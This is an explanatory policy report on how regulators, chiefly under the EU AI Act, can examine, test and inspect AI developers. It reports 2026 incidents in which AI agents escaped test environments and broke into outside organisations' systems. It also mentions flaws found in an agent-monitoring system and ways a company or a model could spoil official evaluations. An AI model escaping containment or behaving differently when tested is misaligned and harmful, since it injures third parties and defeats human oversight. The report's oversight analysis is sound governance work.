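# Supervisory examinations and unannounced inspections of AI developers

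## What AI developers know that regulators do not

Supervisory examinations and on-site inspections let a government get evidence directly from a company instead of relying on what the company chooses to report. In a supervisory examination, officials routinely review a company's records, staff and practices without suspecting wrongdoing. In an on-site inspection, officials visit the company's premises to see its records, equipment and people. The inspection is unannounced if the company gets no warning. Banks, nuclear plants and drug factories have worked under such checks for decades, but the checks are new for AI developers. The EU, China and South Korea have given officials some of these powers, and American lawmakers have proposed them.

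The case for examination and inspection powers starts from an information asymmetry, meaning that the regulated company knows facts bearing on compliance or risk that the regulator does not. Howell (2024) wrote in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* that this problem constrains all regulation, and that AI adds a second problem because people inside the companies are still finding out what their own systems can do. The gap matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. US laws usually define them by whether they used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model.

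### What a developer can see

Some of what a developer knows about a model becomes public after release, because customers complain about the model, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. Outsiders have no such sources for a model that the company keeps for its own staff. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argued that governments cannot reliably find out which internal models exist, what they can do, what they are used for or whether staff follow the stated safety rules. These models often run with fewer restrictions than public ones. Companies use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let internal models read private code, change it and start new training runs.

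Anthropic put an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model into internal use on 24 February 2026. Its testing showed that the model could find and exploit unknown security holes in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic published this information in April in a system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model.

Developers also hold the full test results, while the public gets a summary. Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports on its models, and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several parts of them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February 2026 report, noted how heavily Anthropic's argument relied on non-public evidence: in-house tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research, and a staff survey. METR also saw a private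 version of the August report. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary on that review, Anthropic told the public that AI was accelerating its research by less than a factor of two, but wrote in the private version that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR put one leading indicator at 1.97. Anthropic's two statements do not quite contradict each other, but a regulator who had only the public one would have been more confident than the company was.

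*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists information that developers hold and could report to governments, including the design of current and upcoming training runs, the computing power behind them, how staff collected and filtered the data, and what behaviour the training rewards. The list also includes near misses, which are harms that almost happened. When Kolt and colleagues wrote, the public AI Incident Database had more than 2,000 reports, but it covered only tangible harms from systems already in use. Developers also know when their own review procedures failed or were not adopted.

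Some of the information hidden from regulators is in the logs of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, and the company itself may not know what those logs contain. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the company then searched roughly 141,000 transcripts from its own tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. That set contained a fourth break-in, from January, so the evidence had been on the company's servers for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*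 (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Of the things developers know, disagreements among staff are the least visible to outsiders. A published report gives the company's conclusion but need not mention that an engineer thought a test too easy or that a manager wanted to wait a month. Even when a company asks its staff, much of what they think may not reach outsiders. METR (2026) judged that the survey results Anthropic cited in its February report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions.

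Companies have respectable reasons to keep much of this to themselves, which Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) discuss in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* The share of computing power that a company gives to internal models reveals its research strategy, and a sudden rise might push rivals to speed up. A description of safeguards helps people who want to get round them. They also list a less respectable reason, which is that news of models working for long stretches with little human oversight could attract scrutiny. They propose giving the public summaries and giving regulators and trusted outsiders the details through secure channels. This would protect the secrets, but a regulator would still need a way to know that the details are complete.

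### Hidden facts, hidden conduct and things nobody knows

A regulator may not know certain facts about a model, such as whether it can help a novice make a pathogen. The regulator may also not know what the company did, such as whether it ran the test it promised, whether its monitoring software was running on a given day, or whether anyone read the alerts. Officials with proper access can learn about the model by testing it, without having to trust the company's account. To learn about the company's conduct, they need records and witnesses, because testing the model won't show whether the company did these things.

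A company may in good faith run a safeguard that does not work. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A review of paperwork would have confirmed only that the system existed and was running.

Some things about AI models are unknown even to their developers. In the Mythos system card, Anthropic acknowledged finding oversights late in testing that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. It added that the model scored at or near the maximum on many objectively scored tests, so its judgments relied increasingly on trends and staff impressions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) likewise reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR had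 access to a large amount of internal data when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, but researchers at both organizations remained very unsure how to combine the evidence (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

Inspections can't cure this kind of ignorance, because an official who arrived unannounced would find staff who were also unsure how to interpret the data. But outsiders can stop a company from sounding surer than it is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The January break-in suggests that outside review can also lead a company to discover what it has missed. Nobody at Anthropic had been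 hiding the break-in; staff found the missing transcripts because an outsider was about to read them.

### The tools, from disclosure to investigation

Regulators have a graduated set of tools for closing this gap, and one example shows how they differ. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for dangerous capabilities before its staff use it. In March it finishes a model that writes excellent code. The engineers are eager to use it and start on the 2nd, but the safety team doesn't run the tests until the 16th. The model passes and no harm results, but the company has broken its promise.

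Public disclosure, the lowest level, consists of what the company publishes. Here that would be the promise, and later perhaps a line in a system card confirming that the model passed its tests. The line would be true, but readers would have no dates to compare unless the company gave them. Anthropic disclosed more in the Mythos card. It wrote that, for the first time, it had held a 24-hour internal review of the model's behaviour before wide internal use, to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. Readers still have to rely on the company's account, but disclosure puts a claim in writing that later evidence can contradict.

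A regulator can use a request for information to demand particular documents or answers. If it asks when the tests took place and when the model was first used internally, an honest answer will reveal the breach. But officials have to know what to ask for, and they may not know about a model that exists only inside the company. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, because regulators need information to conduct oversight but can compel it only through oversight.

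A third-party audit is a check by a private body, usually paid by the company it checks. An auditor with access to the usage logs could spot the two-week gap, but the contract determines whether the auditor gets the logs and whether anyone else hears about the gap. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it redacted nothing. METR had much wider access for its later study of research acceleration and could freely publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

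*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine American auditing regimes, in fields such as aviation and telecommunications, to work out which checks governments should do themselves. Public bodies tended to be more involved where the possible harm was large and uncertain, the information sensitive and verification expensive. The paper concludes that public bodies should take a direct part in the model tests that matter most for safety, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. It adds that private firms under public oversight could handle most checks of governance and security. The comparison describes existing divisions of the work but does not measure which works best.

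Model evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. Government testers would probably confirm that the coding model in the example is safe, which is useful to know. But they would not learn that staff had used it untested for a fortnight, because the model behaves the same whether the company tested it on the 2nd or the 16th. A government that relies on model evaluations alone can therefore know a company's products well while knowing very little about its practices.

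Supervisory examinations are aimed at a developer's working habits. Examiners might pick five recent models, ask for each one's test records and access logs, and talk separately to the engineers and the safety team. Because they do not need a tip-off, they can find breaches that nobody has reported. They may also learn why a breach happened, for example because a four-person safety team had a backlog. Examination is part of supervision, which Wills defines in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* as combining standing powers to gather information with discretion over how to act on it. A weakness of examinations is that examiners mostly see what they ask for, and they get it from staff who know the examiners will return.

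In an on-site inspection, inspectors can sit at a terminal and look up which models are running and who has access, instead of relying on an extract that somebody prepared. If the company knows the date, it can tidy up, brief its staff and switch on any systems that should already have been on. Inspectors who arrive without notice see an ordinary day, but they may understand less of what they find if the key engineer is on holiday and nobody else can explain the logs.

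An investigation on suspicion, at the top of the ladder, begins with a complaint, a leak or an accident. It concentrates on one suspected breach, often with stronger powers to seize records or compel testimony. Investigators could probably reconstruct the March episode day by day if one of the engineers reported it, but if nobody did, there would be no investigation, however many times the company did the same thing again.

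### When cheating pays

A little arithmetic shows what inspections have to achieve. Let S be what a company saves by skipping a safeguard, F the fine if it gets caught, and p the chance of getting caught. A company that cares only about money gains on average by cheating when

S > pF.

If skipping the tests saves a developer $10 million and the fine is $600 million, to use invented numbers, the regulator needs at least a 1 in 60 chance of catching the breach to make cheating unprofitable on average. A large fine makes up for rare inspections, so a small inspectorate can in principle deter violations across a large industry.

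The chance of getting caught, p, is the chance that inspectors come multiplied by the chance that they notice the breach. Say they visit one company in twelve each year and spot a skipped safeguard half the time. Then p is 1/24, the expected fine is 25 million dollars, and the company does better to run its tests. Now suppose inspectors announce each visit a week ahead, which gives the company time to fix the breach, so that they notice it in only one visit in a hundred. Then p drops to 1 in 1,200 and the expected fine to half a million. Even if inspectors visited every company every year, p would be 1/100, still below the 1/60 needed to make running the tests worthwhile. The regulator would also have to raise the fine to a billion dollars, or stop announcing visits. People can even learn how to hide breaches when visits are frequent and predictable. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation*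 (2018), a field experiment on fish vendors, found that hiding was about 3.5 times as common under that regime as under any other tested.

All this holds for breaches that a company can repair before the visit. If a developer has switched off its monitoring software to save computing power, someone can switch it on again the night before. Staff can withdraw overly generous access rights and restore them after the inspectors leave. For such breaches, p falls towards zero once the company has notice, and only an unannounced inspection raises it again.

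In the March episode, by contrast, the company can run the missing tests before the inspectors arrive, but it cannot go back and run them on the 1st of March. An announced visit works about as well as an unannounced one as long as the access logs show engineers using the model on the 2nd and the test files carry the date of the 16th. Records can last for months; the transcripts of January's break-in were still there in August. A company could alter or delete the logs, but that takes more people, each of whom may talk, and it can turn a late test into a cover-up. Requiring developers to keep logs that nobody can secretly edit therefore provides some of the benefit of a surprise visit, with less burden on everyone.

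Real companies fit the formula only loosely. In a race between developers, the saving S may come less from avoiding the price of a test than from gaining two weeks on a rival. That lead could be worth far more than 10 million dollars, while the law usually caps F. Managers also fear scandal, and many would run the tests even without inspections. The formula also covers only conduct that a company chooses, so a fine can give a developer a reason to run the test it promised but cannot ensure that the test is good.

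## The EU's powers over general-purpose AI models

The EU's AI Act lets officials use several of these tools on providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do a wide range of tasks. A provider is usually the company that developed the model. Article 2, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any provider that puts such a model on the EU market, even one established outside the EU. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models, described in the Act as carrying "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*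 (2026). The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces them, had no power to compel anyone until 2 August 2026.

### Dialogue

For the first year, the AI Office relied on talks with providers, who sent it information and discussed how they assessed and reduced risks. The European Commission calls these talks "technical compliance dialogues" and describes them as a first tool of choice. It planned to intensify them after August 2026 and to use its formal powers where the talks were not enough. Providers must also tell the Commission once they know that a model in development will be among the most advanced, so officials should hear of some models before release.

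Informal talks are useful in a field where officials may not know what to ask, because an engineer can raise a problem that no questionnaire mentions. But the engineer can also choose not to raise it. The Act sets a specific fine for false or incomplete answers to a formal request, but has no equivalent for omissions in informal talks.

The Act also lets the AI Office open a "structured dialogue" with a company before requesting information, access to a model or corrective measures. Before requesting access, for instance, officials can use the dialogue to find out about the company's internal tests and safeguards. An invitation to a structured dialogue, unlike one to an ordinary meeting, restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine.

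### Requests for information

Article 91 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request the documentation that a provider is already required to draw up, plus any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information sought, the deadline, and the fines for supplying incorrect information. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible if the reply is false or incomplete.

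In the invented example, engineers used a coding model for two weeks before the safety team tested it. Officials could ask the company when its staff first used each recent model and when it ran the tests. The company would have to admit the gap or risk a fine for lying about it, so its answer would deserve more trust than a line in a system card. But the company would still prepare that answer itself. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, advises providers to make someone in the company responsible for each request and to put replies through legal review and accuracy checks. This advice is sensible and probably makes replies more accurate, but it also means that officials see only what remains after legal review.

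Officials have some help deciding what to ask. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). If at least a third of its members agree, the panel can ask the Commission to send a provider a request (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). The AI Office has also opened secure channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other providers' models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). An engineer who knew about the two untested weeks could use the whistleblower channel to tell officials which dates to ask about.

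### Access to the model

The AI Office can also test a model itself. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may then evaluate the model either to check compliance, if the information it obtained under Article 91 was insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel. Such an alert requires a simple majority of the panel. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's powers as designed to escalate in sequence. This is true of compliance checks, but the office can investigate systemic risks without first receiving an insufficient response under Article 91.

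The Act gives little detail on what access involves. It mentions application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program sends requests to another, and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission justified the access rules on grounds of legal certainty and proportionality. Almost every clause of Article 2 of the regulation also blocks a way a company could spoil a test while appearing to cooperate.

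Article 2 allows the Commission to request every level of access that the provider's employees have, and does not limit it to those levels. This is because the public version, though the easiest to give testers, refuses many requests and often has filters around it, so a test would measure the filters along with the model. The provider's staff may be using a helpful-only version.

A company could also connect the testers to a different model from the one it sells, perhaps a more cautious one. Testers who see only questions and answers would struggle to notice. The Commission can therefore demand access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, where testers could check which version is running. It can also ask for the source code and the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. With the weights, testers could train the model a little further and see whether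 it has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use. They can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while they are talking to it, which could help reveal whether it behaves well only when it seems to be under test.

A company could also obstruct testers by slowing their access to the model. Suppose a test needs 100,000 attempts because the testers are looking for a rare failure. At 100 attempts a minute, it takes about 17 hours. If the company limits them to one a minute, it takes 69 days, and the testers will probably settle for a smaller test. The Commission can prevent this by setting minimum requirements for performance, delay and the number of requests the system handles. A general clause also forbids any technical or other constraint that would materially hinder a proper evaluation.

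The Commission may require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. A company that could read the testers' questions would learn what the officials were worried about, and could train its next version to do well on those questions or recognise the testers' traffic and treat it with special care. But companies also use logs to detect misuse and theft, and a company that thinks the officials have misread a result will find it harder to argue without its own record. The Commission can require logging to be switched off only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, so a provider could dispute how much it must switch off.

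A provider can also delay giving access to its model. Developers replace their leading models within months, so test results may be of little use by the time they arrive. The Commission's decision must therefore include a deadline, and the provider must give access without undue delay.

### Who does the testing

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation, which may give a company another way to soften the result. An expert who recently did paid work for the developer, and hopes for more, has a reason to be lenient. Under Article 3 of the Regulation, the Commission has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, and whether they have had a contract with each other in at least the previous 12 months. It also considers the expert's earlier appointments by the Commission. Each expert makes a declaration of interest and has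 to stay independent for the whole appointment.

A recent contract does not automatically disqualify anyone. This is probably wise, because few people can test a frontier model well, and many of them learned how by working with the developers. METR's agreements with Anthropic, for example, would presumably count as such contracts, and the Commission would have to weigh them against METR's experience.

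The developer may object to an expert, but the Commission can end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. A lower standard would let a developer delay an evaluation by challenging one expert after another. Experts must maintain security protocols and protect the developer's secrets, and Articles 8 and 9 contain further rules on confidentiality.

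Article 4 lets the Commission choose experts quickly. It can publish a call for applicants, draw up a standing list and later pick from it without another competition. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or hire experts under the EU's ordinary procurement rules. Unlike most third-party auditors, the experts work for the Commission rather than the company.

### Measures and fines

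Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission can request measures from a provider where necessary and appropriate. It can ask the provider to meet its basic duties, such as those on documentation and copyright. It can ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an Article 92 evaluation has given rise to serious and substantiated concern. Written answers alone are not enough. The Commission can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although this step is harsher, the clause on it does not mention an evaluation.

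A company may offer its own remedy during a structured dialogue. If its model carries systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. In urgent cases, Article 5 of the Regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, and the company must appear on first examination to have broken the Act.

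The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets a single ceiling on fines: 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The ceiling is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission has to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

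The same maximum fine applies to breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request for information, answering one falsely, disregarding a required measure and refusing access to a model. Some commentaries give a lower maximum for refusing access, but Article 101 does not. If the fine for refusing a test were a third of the fine for failing it, a company with something to hide would refuse. A dishonest company has more reason to give a misleading answer, because the maximum fine is no higher and officials may never find out, whereas the Commission would notice every refusal.

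The actual fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, so a refusal might still draw a smaller fine than a serious violation. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response of up to 50 pages. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### No right of entry

Articles 91 to 93 of the Act provide for requests, evaluations and measures. Neither they nor the fifteen articles of Regulation 2026/1755 give officials a right to enter a company's premises. Article 75a of the Act does contain entry powers, but they concern AI systems. For models, the closest power is access to the hosting infrastructure. The Regulation treats this as a form of technical access that the provider has to supply, although it might be read to include a visit to a data centre. Companies send documents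 to the Commission digitally, by registered mail if that proves impossible, or by hand to its address as a last resort.

Officials also have no express power to question an engineer of their choice. People authorised to represent the company, or its lawyers, answer requests. They may answer honestly without knowing, for example, that the safety team had a backlog in March.

Every formal step also gives the company notice. A request for access has to state its purpose and reasons and set a deadline. A developer that has switched off its monitoring software can restore it before replying and then describe the system accurately. A question about whether the software was running last month would be harder to evade, because the company would have to lie in writing. Where a breach leaves records, a request may work nearly as well as a visit, provided officials ask for the logs rather than a summary.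 Article 91 seems broad enough to allow this, since it covers any additional information necessary to assess compliance.

One provision of the Regulation could let officials follow a company's daily work more closely. When a provider shares information in real time, through an API or similar means, the Commission decides how and for how long. In principle, officials could watch a live record of whether the monitoring software was on. But the provision governs only how information is shared, not what a company must share, so the Commission would have to justify a demand for such a record under another article.

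Officials could still miss a model that the company never mentioned, an argument among staff that nobody wrote down, or a habit of ignoring alerts. Three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They called for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, computing power and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A right to enter offices in the EU would help only partly, since OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in the United States.

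### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggested. Mätzler had found the AI Office very cooperative until then. The office now expected companies to have their documents ready. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties.

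Accounts differ on how many companies received which questions. The Commission said on 1 September that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report in The Star. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia. But Nemko Digital, citing the news site Euractiv, described two separate sets of requests, with copyright questions for more than 30 companies and security questions for selected developers of the most advanced models. Perhaps many companies got the basic questions and a few also got the security questions, which would fit Mätzler's description. The Commission has not named the recipients. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received requests, and none had replied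 by the time it published.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. This rewards companies for talking to the Commission early. It also means that the AI Office may have only informal answers from some developers, and the Act has no specific penalty if those answers turn out to be incomplete.

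The security questions were mostly about companies' conduct. Officials asked how companies protect their models and buildings, and whether they could prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model. They also asked what access companies give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Testing a model would answer few of these questions. A company's records and staff could show whether it acted on an evaluator's advice, but for now the AI Office has to ask for the records or take the company's word.

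### OpenAI and Anthropic

The question about breaking out became a practical one that summer, when OpenAI's models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a host for AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's Claude broke into other organisations. The Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies by 1 August, the day before its powers took effect, according to a Reuters report published by ARY News as *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The companies handed over documents voluntarily.

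The AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The German news agency dpa-AFX reported the requests on 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026), so the voluntary phase lasted ten weeks at most. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting that day on models escaping control, according to the European Commission. The experts warned that many incidents might be going unreported and that leading developers' security and safety practices were inadequate for the models they were building, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cited Euronews.

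Press accounts do not list what was missing from the voluntary documents, but the Commission's questions suggest what it was. According to Uuk, citing the news site Rapporteur, officials wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. They also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Asking for a count was reasonable, since Anthropic's own first count had missed a break-in. A voluntary account may describe each known incident in detail and still leave officials unsure whether the list is complete.

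### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The requests also started a legal argument, because both companies were testing their models when the break-ins happened. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks its drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and that it would be a stretch to treat an escaped agent as one the company had put into service.

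An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews the opposing view. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

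The comparison makes sense as policy but is harder to defend as a reading of the Act. An agent that breaks into people's computers harms them whether or not it was on sale, and a law that ignored escapes would leave out some of the situations in which a model is most dangerous. But the definition depends on what the company is doing with the model and whether it has put the model on the market, and it has no exception for models that escape. The Act does define systemic risk partly by a model's actual effects on public security, but that definition only classifies models the Act already covers. A company facing a fine of 3% of its turnover would surely argue this in court.

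The Commission may have a narrower argument that doesn't require showing that the Act governs testing. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market and must assess the risks of those models. If an escaped model later goes on sale, or a model already on sale depends on the same people and safeguards, the Commission could use the escape as evidence of how well the company assesses those risks.

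This argument would not help much with a model that a company never sells. Suppose a developer keeps its best model for its own staff, who use it every day for a year to write the company's software. That is hard to call prototyping, but the Act covers models that a provider places on the EU market, so officials would still have to show that this model, or a product built on it, counts as being on that market. The internal models that Kwon and Casper worry about may therefore remain partly outside the Act. A right of entry would not change that, because inspectors can check only what the law covers.

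### Staff and the state of the cases

Before its powers took effect, the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. These figures come from a parliamentary reply by Virkkunen, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also supports the Office, and Anthropic had offered ENISA access to the Mythos model. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

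The safety unit's forty staff can review many questionnaires. Of the 30 or so companies that received a request, many got only copyright questions, so the safety staff can concentrate on a handful of developers. A full evaluation would take much more staff time, since a few people with access to a model's weights and hosting systems could be busy with one developer for weeks. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, noted criticism within the EU of both the pace and the resourcing of enforcement.

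The Commission has not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that it was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It has not found that either company broke the Act. Article 5 of the Regulation lets the Commission request more documents or access to a model before it opens proceedings. Opening them would start the procedure that can end in a fine. The companies could then contest the Commission's reading of the testing exemption, first in their replies to its findings and later before the Court of Justice.

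## Unannounced inspections of AI systems under EU law

EU officials can arrive without notice to check on an AI system, but they have no express right to enter a developer's offices to check on a model. A system is the product people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. It usually consists of a model with an interface, filters and instructions. The power to inspect systems comes from the EU's general law on product checks, which also covers goods such as toys.

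### A power taken from product law

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires member states to give certain minimum powers to their market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products on the market obey the law. These include the power to carry out "unannounced on-site inspections and physical checks of products" (Article 14(4)(d)) and to enter any premises, land or means of transport that a company uses for its business, to find breaches and obtain evidence (Article 14(4)(e)). Officials can also open investigations on their own initiative.

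Member states decide how their authorities exercise these powers. Depending on the country, an authority may act on its own, go through another public body, or need a court's approval first.

The AI Act extends these powers to AI systems by broadening two terms in the older law. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*, "product" now includes every AI system the Act covers, and "economic operator" includes every operator it covers. Operators include deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work. Inspectors can therefore visit an employer that uses a hiring tool as well as the company that made it. Visiting the employer may be the better way to find out whether anyone reads the rejected applications.

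Inspectors of AI systems depend much more on records than toy inspectors, who can take a product off the shelf and test it. The Act sets strict requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit. For these systems, Article 74(12) gives authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data. The access must be relevant and limited to what the authority needs for its tasks, and the provider can supply it remotely, for instance through an API.

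Article 74(13) sets stricter conditions for source code. The authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. Inspectors who suspected that a hiring tool marks down women, for example, would first compare its scores for men and women, study the training data and run their own tests. They could demand the code only if these steps did not settle the question. A surprise visit is therefore more likely to produce documents and data than code. Even with the code, inspectors might learn little about why the tool behaves as it does, because that depends largely on the model weights, which Article 74(13) does not mention.

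### Testing on real people

Inspectors can also arrive before a high-risk system goes on sale if the company is testing it on real people, for example by using a new hiring tool in an actual recruitment round. *Article 60* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the company to send the authority a plan first. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to another six. Participants must normally give informed consent, qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

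In return, member states must let their authorities carry out unannounced inspections of these tests, on site or remotely. Surprise is useful because most of the conditions concern what staff do each day. If a plan says that a recruiter will review every rejection, the authority can confirm this only by visiting or checking the records. The authority also knows from the plan where and when to go, so it can inspect products it would otherwise not have heard of.

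The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, extended this kind of testing to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Member states may also allow tests of AI in other products, including vehicles and aircraft, and the same inspection powers apply to those tests.

These powers would not have applied to the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems. Article 60 concerns high-risk systems that a company deliberately tests in real conditions, and both developers had meant to keep their models in closed test environments.

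### Systems under the AI Office

National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for supervising two groups. The first is systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, including when the model and the system come from different companies in the same corporate group. The second is AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the EU's Digital Services Act.

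National authorities still supervise some sensitive uses of AI systems built on a provider's own model. These include AI in products covered by the EU safety laws, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

The AI Office supervises the company that provides the system, but not its ordinary customers. If a Spanish employer uses an American company's chatbot to sift job applications, Spanish officials supervise the employer and the AI Office supervises the chatbot's provider. If a Spanish software firm builds its own hiring tool on the American model, Spanish officials supervise the tool as well, because the model and the system then have different providers. A national authority with good reason to suspect a breach involving a system that the AI Office supervises can ask the Office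 to look into it, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act.

### From the decision to the door

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, which the Omnibus added, sets out how the AI Office inspects. The Office must inform the market surveillance authority of the country where the company or its legal representative is based "prior to" the inspection. It must tell the company the subject and purpose of the visit, the possible fines and the right to go to the Court of Justice, but only "when conducting" the inspection. The wording suggests that officials can give the company this information at the door.

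The order of proceedings also allows surprise inspections. The AI Office must notify a company when it opens a formal investigation, but it can use its inspection powers before then. If it wants to see how the company normally operates, it should inspect before opening the investigation.

A company might still argue that Article 18 of the 2019 Regulation entitled it to a warning. The article, which also applies to the AI Office, gives companies at least ten working days to comment before an authority takes a measure or decision, except in urgent cases. A court would probably reject the argument, because applying this rule to the decision to inspect would make the power to arrive unannounced nearly useless.

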